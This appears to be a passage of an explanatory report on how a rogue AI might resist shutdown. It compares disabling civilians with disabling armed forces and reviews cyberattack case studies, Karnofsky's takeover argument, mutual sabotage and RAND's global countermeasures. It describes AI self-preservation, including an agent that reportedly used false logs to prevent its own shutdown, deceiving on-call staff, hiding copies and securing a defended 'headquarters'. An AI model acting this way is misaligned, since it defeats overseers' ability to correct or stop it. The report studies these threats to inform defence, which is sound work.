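| Stored fuel and supplies | Days or weeks of fuel, which units need in order to move | Hardly any needed to switch off a machine | Armed forces |
| Security spending | Very high | High at cloud companies, low at many smaller firms | Civilians |
| Shared suppliers | Some, but weapons differ widely | A few software, cloud and telephone companies serve nearly everyone | Civilians |
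| How long the effect must last | Until the AI no longer needs the site | The same | Neither |
| Visibility of the attack | Likely to look like the start of a war | Can pass for an ordinary outage | Civilians |

These criteria don't carry equal weight. The Pentagon asked Congress for $14.5 billion for its cyberspace activities in fiscal year 2025, and no colocation company has a comparable budget, but spending on network security has little effect on whether a technician can switch off a breaker by hand. Time also matters, because governments would normally turn to companies and the police first, so an AI that needs only a day to move elsewhere may never face soldiers.

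### What the audits of American weapons found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used the Pentagon's own tests from 2012 to 2017 to examine how well American weapons would withstand hackers (*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, 2018). Nearly all the major weapon programs that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that an adversary could use to disrupt their missions. In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day.

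The crews often failed to notice intrusions. One test team worked inside a system undetected for several weeks. When another team caused a system to restart, the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. On a third system, the warning indicator was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it.

Repairs were slow as well. In one program, staff had corrected only 1 of 20 flaws that an earlier assessment had found. Officials from another program told GAO that they were supposed to install software fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing a fix on a complex weapon could take months.

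Some program officials dismissed the results as unrealistic because testers had received more information than a real enemy would have. But GAO also reported that most tests lasted only a few days or weeks, and one team had just 41 hours, while a determined adversary could spend years on the same target. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably knew about only a fraction of the flaws. The tests covered weapons still under development, so engineers had a chance to fix problems before soldiers received them.

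GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the latest follow-up, covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs. It tracks when programs run their security tests, not how the weapons perform in them, so it can't show whether weapons have become harder to hack. Fewer major programs than the year before completed key cybersecurity assessments in time for the decisions they should inform. Of 19 programs on a fast track for prototyping and fielding, only four had done so or planned to. The Air Force has scheduled two important security tests of the B-52 bomber's new radar for after production starts, when flaws are harder to fix.

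The Pentagon has also cut back its oversight of weapons testing. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered its operational testing office, DOT&E, to drop all functions that the law does not require and reduce its civilian staff, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 173 weapon programs on its oversight list that month and then removed 90, some because the Pentagon had canceled them or merged them with others.

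These audits show that a capable attacker could get into many American weapons, but not that the attacker could disable an army. The weaknesses GAO describes differ from weapon to weapon, so disabling an army would require preparing a separate attack for each type and carrying them all out at about the same time.

### Forces that keep fighting

DOT&E tests whole commands as well as single weapons. Its teams attack forces' networks during exercises, and DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* reports 45 such assessments in fiscal year 2021. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* (2019) reported that critical missions remained at high risk of disruption. Its testers now advise commanders to assume that enemies are already inside their networks, because years of assessments support that assumption.

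The exercises also let troops practice operating under attack, and commands almost always do better in their next assessment, according to DOT&E. But the office has too few skilled attackers to imitate the most capable states. David McKeown, a Pentagon official, told a conference in 2025 that he doubted the combatant commands, which run American operations around the world, understood what weaknesses in their weapons meant for their missions (Breaking Defense, 2025).

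War provides better evidence than exercises. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's military used, but Ukrainian forces fought on. Each army has since fought for years while the other jammed its radios and satellite navigation. Jamming is not hacking, but it also cuts connections that units rely on, and soldiers have adapted, for example by steering drones through long fiber-optic cables.

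Armed forces prepare to operate without their usual communications, navigation, energy and water supplies. American units plan several ways of communicating before a mission, including an emergency method such as a messenger. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly out of concern about cyberattacks. Army policy requires bases to be able to supply their critical missions with energy and water for at least 14 days, while many data centers store a day or two of diesel.

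Attackers have also struggled against much smaller military targets. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, describes US cyber operations against the command and guidance systems of North Korean missile tests. The operations failed to halt North Korea's weapons development, even though the United States has some of the world's best hackers and North Korea is a poor country.

### How Ukraine got its power back

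For civilians, the best-documented case is the cyberattack on Ukraine's electricity grid on December 23, 2015, which left about 225,000 customers of three regional companies in western Ukraine without power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* calls it the first confirmed cyber operation to take down energy infrastructure. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, attributes it to hackers working for the Russian state.

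The attackers disconnected substations, impaired remote control by damaging computers that staff needed, and tied up telephone lines so that customers could not report the outage. Power still returned everywhere within about six hours because workers went to the substations and switched the equipment back on by hand, as CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* describes. CCDCOE is a cyber defense center in Estonia that works with NATO.

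Workers restored power manually long before anyone had restored the control systems. Two months later, all three companies were still running under constrained operations, according to the investigators' statement in Tripwire's *U.S. ICS-CERT Confirms Cyber Intrusions Behind Ukraine Power Outages* (2016).

These attackers wanted to open the breakers, whereas someone protecting an AI would need to keep them closed. But crews who can reach a substation and close a breaker by hand can also open one, so taking away their remote controls would have delayed a disconnection by hours at most.

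Attackers hit Ukraine's grid again a year later. Engineers restored power by 1:05 a.m. on December 18, 2016, a little over an hour after it failed. They had to consider both broken equipment and an attack as possible causes, according to C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017). Ukrainian crews were used to switching by hand, though, and a utility with fewer field workers and more automation would probably need longer.

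More recent attacks followed a similar pattern. On December 29, 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and damaged control equipment. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept producing electricity. The attackers also broke into a heating plant that serves nearly half a million people, but failed to cut off the heat.

Some civilian outages last for weeks. In May 2024, criminals disabled the electronic records of Ascension, an American company with about 140 hospitals, which did not restore them everywhere until mid-June. The hospitals stayed open, but nurses and doctors wrote orders on paper, and some hospitals sent ambulances elsewhere. In December 2023, a cyberattack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile network, cut off about 24 million subscribers, and the company needed eight days to restore all its main services. Many customers bought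 SIM cards from competitors in the meantime.

Hospitals and phone companies have to keep complicated services running during an outage, which they do slowly and with more mistakes. A data-center technician who wants to stop an AI has a much simpler job, because switching off a rack doesn't require patient records or a billing system. An outage like Kyivstar's would still matter if the order to shut down had to come over the affected network.

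### Speed, intensity and control

In both the military and the civilian cases, attackers got in and did damage, but people usually recovered or worked around it. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer (2021) argues that such operations tend to disappoint because an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. Speed is how quickly the attacker can prepare and act, intensity is how much harm the operation does, and control is how well the attacker can produce the intended effect and nothing else.

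The argument starts from the need for secrecy. A cyberattacker uses someone else's system against its owner, which takes time because the attacker must first learn how the system works and find its weaknesses. Maschmeyer's summary in Lawfare adds that victims who discover the operation can neutralize it with fairly simple steps, such as canceling stolen credentials and fixing the flaw. An attacker who rushes is more likely to make a mistake that reveals the operation. Doing great harm usually requires entering better-protected and less familiar systems, which takes longer and makes surprises more likely.

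The Ukrainian grid attack fits this account. The attackers spent at least six months inside the companies' networks preparing for an outage of up to six hours. The NotPetya malware of 2017 was more intense but less controlled. It hit Ukraine first, then spread to shipping, drug and food companies in many countries, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. In Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*, Maschmeyer concludes from Russia's five major disruptive operations in the conflict in Ukraine that cyberattacks will have only modest strategic value. His later book extends the argument to Cold War covert operations, according to a review by Ewbank (2025).

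Healey (2022), a cyber conflict researcher at Columbia University, objected that the theory ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) answered that states can use cyber operations in many strategic contexts, but that every operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trade-off. He added that such operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goal becomes more important and urgent.

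An article in War on the Rocks argues that American cyber operations are slow because US Cyber Command inherited a culture of patience from the National Security Agency, which gathers intelligence over months and years. On this account, operations that could help within hours of a crisis take weeks or months, although the technology doesn't require it. If this is right, the trade-off comes partly from how people work, and an attacker organized differently could avoid some of it.

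Preventing a shutdown is both important and urgent, so on Maschmeyer's view it is a poor use for a cyberattack. The attacker can avoid some of the urgency by preparing before anyone suspects the AI, which leaves the defenders in a hurry instead. But preparing makes discovery more likely, and defenders who find the intrusion early may shut the AI down sooner.

### Do AI attackers escape the trade-off?

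AI most clearly makes cyberattacks faster. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that attackers use AI to work faster and on a larger scale, and that AI agents can now carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. In one example from February 2026, a person with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack on poorly protected devices.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far they can get in cyberattacks without human help. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. In December 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about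 every eight months, and it has since reported a shorter doubling time.

No staff defended AISI's simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model's success is therefore much better evidence of how quickly AI can learn a network than of whether it can stay there while people try to remove it. GAO also reports that no widely accepted criteria exist for assessing how good generative AI is at attack or defense.

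AI can also prepare many attacks at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team of people needs six months to prepare an attack on one organization and a copy of an AI needs one week. To attack 50 organizations on the same day, people would need 50 teams working for six months, or one team working for 25 years. Ten copies of the AI would need five weeks. Having many separate targets is one of the main protections that armed forces and civilians share, and this ability weakens it. The copies need chips, so an AI hiding on a few servers would lose much of the advantage.

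Intensity probably improves less. Damaging physical equipment requires knowledge of that particular equipment, and some of that knowledge isn't on any network. An AI can read manuals faster than a person, but it can't inspect a breaker cabinet whose owner never documented it.

The evidence on control is less favorable to the attacker. OpenAI's agents exposed themselves in July 2026 by overloading a server they were using. A rogue AI needs more control than most attackers because it depends on the same power, networks and technicians that its attack would disrupt. An operation as intense and poorly controlled as NotPetya could shut down the AI's own data center.

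GAO reports that defenders also use AI to search their software for flaws and to read large amounts of network data quickly, much as Hugging Face's staff did in July. Defenders still have to install the fixes, which took months for some of the weapons GAO examined.

AI attackers of 2026 seem to be less limited in speed than earlier attackers, but just as limited in control. This helps them most against targets where a short disruption is enough, and least where they need to disable equipment for a long time without damaging anything nearby.

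### Why civilians may be the easier target

Few people can stop a rogue AI running at a known site. At night, these may be two technicians at the data center, one person on call at the firm that runs the AI, and a few managers who can authorize a shutdown. An attacker who misleads or delays all of them has blocked most of the useful ways to stop the AI, whereas misleading a few officers would leave most of an army intact.

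Armed forces also have a single chain of command and staff on duty at all hours to receive orders. Among civilians, only officials or courts can order the utility, the data center's owner and the network companies to act together, and none of these organizations has to share a warning with the others.

Large shared suppliers are another weakness, since one fault can affect several of the companies at once. Military forces also buy commercial software, and GAO found that many weapons rely on it, but the forces usually keep separate radios and networks for the most important orders.

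An attack on civilians also provokes a weaker reaction. Data center staff who lose their email usually call the help desk, while military leaders who lose contact with their units may suspect a foreign enemy and put other forces on alert, which could also endanger the AI's power supply and networks.

### Why they may be harder

The lack of a single command also makes civilians harder to disable, because disabling one organization leaves the rest working. Each has its own staff, buildings and records, and most can act on their own if the AI is on their property. For example, a data center's owner can switch off a rack without approval from a utility or the military.

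A civilian's part in a shutdown is also physically easier than a soldier's. Soldiers have to travel, find the building, get in and avoid harming people. They may need fuel, vehicles, maps and legal approval. Technicians are already inside and know which breaker feeds which row. Like the Ukrainian crews, they can work without their computers.

Many other people also have similar skills. If an attacker somehow kept one company's technicians away, the owner could call in electricians from another firm, and the utility has trained crews of its own. NERC runs a national exercise every two years in which utilities practice responding to cyberattacks and physical attacks on the grid. Utility crews also get practice during storms, when they regularly work with damaged lines and poor communications.

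Finally, the attacker needs many of these civilians to keep its chips running but has little use for soldiers. It could try to disable an army without harming itself, provided nobody retaliated by attacking the power grid.

These arguments mostly apply at different times. Before anyone has decided on a shutdown, the small number of people and their lack of coordination help the attacker. Afterwards, the technicians' access to the machines and the supply of replacements help the defenders. The argument that civilians are easier to disable than armed forces therefore depends mainly on deception and delay, and an AI is unlikely to physically overpower them with a cyberattack alone.

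### Verdicts for situations A, B and C

In situation A, where the AI runs only on its developer's machines, preventing a shutdown for a few days is easier than disabling armed forces, probably much easier. The people who would stop the AI work for one company and often use the same logins, chat service and monitoring tools, so one compromise could affect many of them. An AI that works inside the company may already have access to some of those systems. It may only need to convince a few on-call staff that nothing serious is happening, which OpenAI's staff concluded on their own in June 2026.

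Holding off the developer for months would be much harder. The company could send people to the data centers, hire outside electricians and ask the government for help. The attacker would face a growing number of people, and in time police and soldiers, so holding off the developer would eventually require disabling armed forces too.

In situation B, where the AI runs on another company's identifiable machines, preventing a shutdown is easier than disabling armed forces as long as nobody suspects the AI. The colocation agent prevented a shutdown by using false logs, and few firms of that size have a team that could investigate an agent at night.

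But the firm and the data center's owner are separate companies, an advantage that developers with their own data centers lack. Once the owner concludes from a hospital's records that the agent is dangerous, an attacker has to stop technicians it may never have encountered from using equipment it may not be able to reach. A cyberattack is then unlikely to keep the agent running for more than a few hours. Disabling an army would be far harder.

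In situation C, where copies run on many machines in unknown places or several countries, disabling the civilians would be much harder than in A or B. The attacker would have to stop cloud providers, network companies and police forces in dozens of countries at once and for a long time. That may be as hard as disabling the armed forces of several countries. It would also be self-defeating, because the copies rent their servers from those cloud providers and communicate over those networks.

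The AI doesn't have to attempt it, though, if nobody finds the copies, and soldiers are no better than cloud providers at finding them. Hiding scattered copies is therefore easier than either kind of attack, and the AI's skill at breaking into new machines matters more than its ability to disable the people searching for it.

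## When would armed forces be needed?

Armed forces are a threat to an AI that intends to stay for years at a known site, though they are poorly suited to finding hidden copies. If companies and police cannot reach the machines, a government can still send troops or missiles. Some writers therefore see armies as the decisive obstacle for a rogue AI.

### Karnofsky's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier imagined an AI so much cleverer than people that it could invent weapons to overpower any army. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were very many of them and they worked together against people. He leaves open why AIs would want to do this.

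The large numbers come from the gap between training a model and running it. Karnofsky assumes that training a human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then supply

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of running time, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves.

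Karnofsky accepts that this would not help the AIs much if most of their servers were in a few places, because people who recognized the danger could attack them or shut them down. The AIs would need what he calls a headquarters, property where they can run servers and factories safely. They could bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting it for them, or convince a company's staff that its servers were doing ordinary work. AIs that already operated military drones might defend some territory themselves or make a deal with a government. Once the headquarters had weapons and human allies, other governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. It could then grow until the AIs there and elsewhere could overpower everyone else.

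Karnofsky calls the details speculative, but the headquarters would not have to be enormous. A modern AI chip does at least 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. On his assumptions, a 100-megawatt site could run about 670,000 copies of the AI. Running all 300 million copies would take roughly 45 gigawatts, which nobody could hide.

The main reply is that armies matter only after civilians have failed to stop the AIs. In Karnofsky's own account, the AIs first have to get past landlords, cloud companies and a company's staff, mostly by deceiving or paying them. If any of them switched the machines off in time, soldiers would have no headquarters to attack.

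An AI that had blocked only technicians and police would be safe only until a government sent soldiers. The prospect of force also helps civilians, since a data-center owner has less reason to refuse an order if marshals can break down the door. Karnofsky is probably right about what an AI needs to hold a known site permanently, but whether it gets that far depends mostly on civilians.

### What would bring soldiers in

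Armed forces would most clearly be needed if a state sheltered the AI. Police have no power abroad, and the host government may have an army. Other governments can try persuasion and sanctions first, but if those fail, only armed forces can reach the machines. Military action is realistic mainly against weaker states, because an attack on a data center in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war.

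Armed people may also defend a site in a country whose government wants it closed. Police can often handle this themselves, though slowly. In 1993 the FBI besieged an armed religious group near Waco, Texas, for 51 days. It cut off the electricity and borrowed armored vehicles from the Army, and the siege ended in a fire that killed more than 70 people. A rogue AI could do a great deal in 51 days if it could still communicate, so anyone besieging a data center would have to cut its network connections first, including any satellite dishes. Then they could wait for its generators to run out of fuel.

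Sometimes police would have too few people. Suppose officials wanted to close 200 buildings within the same hour, so that no copy of the AI could react to the loss of the others. At 20 people per building, they would need 4,000 people, all with transport, secure radios and instructions that don't leak. Few police forces could arrange this in a day, but a large army could.

American law makes it harder to send troops to a data center. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars federal troops from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. The main exception, the Insurrection Act, lets the president use troops against a rebellion, or where violence prevents the authorities from enforcing the law. The 1878 act doesn't cover National Guard units under a governor's command, so a governor could probably send them with fewer legal difficulties than the president could.

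Soldiers would also have to act if the AI commanded human or robot fighters. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could work with unwitting or allied people to build large numbers of robots with hidden controls. Human fighters seem more plausible for now, because robots still depend on people to repair and recharge them. An AI with money could hire guards through an ordinary security company. The guards might not know they were working for an AI, in which case police could end the arrangement by telling them.

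The last case is a collapse of public order, in which technicians stay home because the roads are dangerous or their families need them. Soldiers would then mostly protect the people who know how to stop the AI. They could escort a data center's night shift to work, guard a substation, or keep a crowd away from a building while electricians cut its power.

### Soldiers as drivers and electricians

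Armed forces could be useful long before any fighting, because they have trucks, aircraft, generators and radios that work when public networks fail. A helicopter could take a shutdown order and two technicians to a remote site in an hour. Military satellite links could connect officials whose telephones were down. If the AI is running on machines that can be identified, such help seems much more likely to matter than weapons.

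Soldiers can also fill in for absent civilian workers. After President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in 1981, hundreds of military controllers helped keep the airports open. The US Army's 249th Engineer Battalion specializes in generating and distributing electricity, including after disasters. Its soldiers could shut down a data center's generators and battery units if the staff were absent, though they would need floor plans and more time than people who knew the building.

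A wide power cut would create more work of this kind. After Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, the Army Corps of Engineers installed well over a thousand emergency generators at hospitals, water plants and other essential sites. If officials knew the military could do this quickly, they might be more willing to cut power to a region where a rogue AI was running. But generators are scarce in a large emergency, and the Army buys much of its fuel from the same suppliers as everyone else.

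### What happened when drones hit Amazon's data centers

The best evidence so far of what military attacks do to data centers comes from the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, a data-center research and advisory company, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

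The drones damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage, according to Fortune (2026). The first attack took two of AWS's three availability zones (groups of one or more nearby data centers) in the Emirates offline and disrupted roughly 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Banks, a ride-hailing company and a food-delivery company had trouble. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that AWS still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted at the end of April.

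The outcome was worse in Bahrain, where AWS lost one zone in March and the loss of a second in April took the whole region offline. On September 15 the company announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirates zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). It was still trying to restore the other two Emirates zones and did not expect more news about Bahrain until early 2027.

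A few drones can therefore put a data center out of action for months, and sometimes for good. But most customers kept running because they moved to other regions, as AWS urged, before Bahrain went offline. The business news site EnterpriseAM was back online within days, after it switched to another AWS region and restored missing data from its own computers. A rogue AI on the same servers could have left in the same way, with about a month to do so between the first damage in Bahrain and the loss of the region.

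Missiles and drones would work much better if somebody cut the site's connections first, or if the attackers struck every site at once. They also destroy disks where investigators might have found the addresses of other copies of the AI, whereas a technician who turns off a rack leaves its disks intact.

In response to the attacks, the Emirates are considering spreading out the buildings of a planned AI complex and using underground, blast-resistant structures, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. That would protect the machines from an enemy, but also protect a rogue AI that had taken them over. The site would still need fuel, cooling and staff, so the people inside could still stop the AI.

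### Can states deter one another with sabotage?

A government might prefer to stop a foreign AI project before anyone loses control of it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states will do this by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack first.

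Hendrycks and his co-authors consider a state that races to build an AI vastly better than humans. Losing control of the AI would endanger every country, and keeping control might let the state dominate the others. Either way, rivals have a reason to disable the project, and a government that expects this has less reason to start one. They think the major powers are already in this situation, because data centers are easy to damage and hard to protect.

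They describe a ladder of increasingly hostile measures:

- espionage against the developer
- covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run
- open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats physical strikes as probably unnecessary. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that governments explain to each other how they would escalate, build large data centers far from cities, allow inspections and keep advanced chips away from terrorists. It also mentions off-switches that several states would control jointly.

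The proposal might reduce the risk of a rogue AI by slowing the most dangerous projects. Its escalation ladder would also be useful if a state sheltered an escaped AI, because it offers steps between a diplomatic protest and a missile strike. Sabotage also seems suited to AI development, since a rival could spoil a months-long training run by repeatedly interrupting it.

However, the threat works only if rivals can tell when a project becomes dangerous. Satellites can show a large data center and its power supply, but not whether its chips are being used to train a new kind of AI or to answer customers' questions. A state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. This is less of a problem for nuclear deterrence, because a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. Inspections would help, but a state has to agree to them, and the states that worry their rivals most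 may be the least willing.

Sabotage may also only cause a delay. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can resume on other machines after an attack, as AWS's customers resumed their work elsewhere. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to hide and spread out its data centers, which makes any AI running there harder for its own people to find and stop. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that burying the largest sites would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. The plans in the Emirates suggest that some governments might accept part of that cost.

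Escalation is another danger. A government whose data center fails may mistake a faulty pump for an attack, or blame the wrong country for a real one. If it retaliates against a nuclear power, the attempt to prevent an AI catastrophe could cause a nuclear one. Hendrycks and his co-authors emphasize clear communication because of this risk.

The most important limit in the case of a rogue AI is that the threat deters governments but gives an AI that has already escaped no reason to stop. The authors concede that after a powerful system gets loose "there may be no wrestling back control". They also warn that armed forces could become so dependent on AI that a country could not defend itself without it. Forces that dependent could hardly serve as the last resort against the same systems.

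*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes an alternative in which the United States makes its AI industry more resilient and develops defenses against rivals' AI-enabled military forces, without trying to restrict the pace of AI progress. This avoids the risks of attacking foreign data centers but gives up a possible way to stop another country's reckless project.

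### Three worldwide options

If a rogue AI has already spread around the world, a government can't stop it by attacking one country's data centers. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice in such a case, assuming an imminent, catastrophic danger to people's well-being and to the survival of the American government. It leaves out strikes on power plants and data centers because Vermeer thought the military could not easily carry them out worldwide.

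The most drastic option is the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, which Gruetzemacher and the MIRI researchers also listed among the possible last resorts. Vermeer worked out how many explosions it would take. One explosion affects more than a million square kilometers, but the pulse comes close to full strength over only about 100,000 of them. Covering the contiguous United States strongly would take 50 to 100 detonations. The world has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

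15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150

detonations. By the same arithmetic, all the world's land would need 1,500, which is close to the number of long-range nuclear warheads the United States keeps deployed. There would also have to be a pause of unknown length between detonations, because the atmosphere needs time to recover.

Vermeer finds that the plan would make sense only if four things were true:

- The pulse damages the electronics the AI depends on. Nobody can know this without trying it, and buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts it to about a tenth, and large computing facilities may be among the better-protected buildings.
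- The United States has enough suitable warheads and missiles. It probably does for a list of known sites, such as all the data centers in one country.
- The attack hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to fight back. If the AI had protected robots or backups, people would have wrecked their own power and communications for little.
- Other nuclear powers don't retaliate, even though the explosions would look exactly like a first strike unless Washington had convinced them otherwise.

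He thinks it is extremely unlikely that all four would hold. The first is a particular problem for stopping copies in data centers, because the pulse might ruin the electricity grid but leave well-shielded servers running on their generators. This would be much like the ordinary blackouts in Virginia and Spain, except that nobody could restore the grid for a long time.

The second option is to shut down the internet, either by disrupting the systems that direct its traffic or by disconnecting the main physical links. This would depend much more on companies cooperating than on soldiers. The American government would have to simultaneously gain control of nearly all the big companies that carry international traffic, though most of them are probably abroad. The shutdown would also have to take effect quickly and prevent the AI from finding other routes.

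Vermeer doubts this last assumption most. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private connections. Disabling the busiest 10 or 20 exchange points and some groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but a capable AI could pass messages between its copies with much less than normal service. Even after a complete shutdown, people would have to find and remove the copies without using the internet, while payments, emergency services and many factories were failing.

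His third option is to release other AI tools against the rogue one. Besides his hunter/killer system, he considers what a RAND colleague calls "digital vermin". These programs would copy themselves onto the machines the rogue AI was using and take up computing power, leaving less for the AI. They would have to adapt faster than the AI could remove them. A built-in off switch would let people get rid of them later, but the AI might find and use it first.

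Vermeer shares Gruetzemacher's doubt that a hunter/killer system could win while remaining under human control. Its main advantage is computing power, since defenders could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI might have to rely on stolen machines. Vermeer considers AI tools relatively more likely to work than the other two options, but also highly speculative.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is a reliable solution. Combining them might help, for instance by shutting down the internet while AI tools remove the copies, but even that might not be enough. His analysis is preliminary. Gruetzemacher was one of the people who peer-reviewed it for RAND, so their similar views are not fully independent. Vermeer wants governments to agree on their responses before a crisis so many countries can act locally at the same time. If they know which machines the AI is using, he would rather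 they cut power to a group of data centers, or to a region, than set off a nuclear weapon in space.
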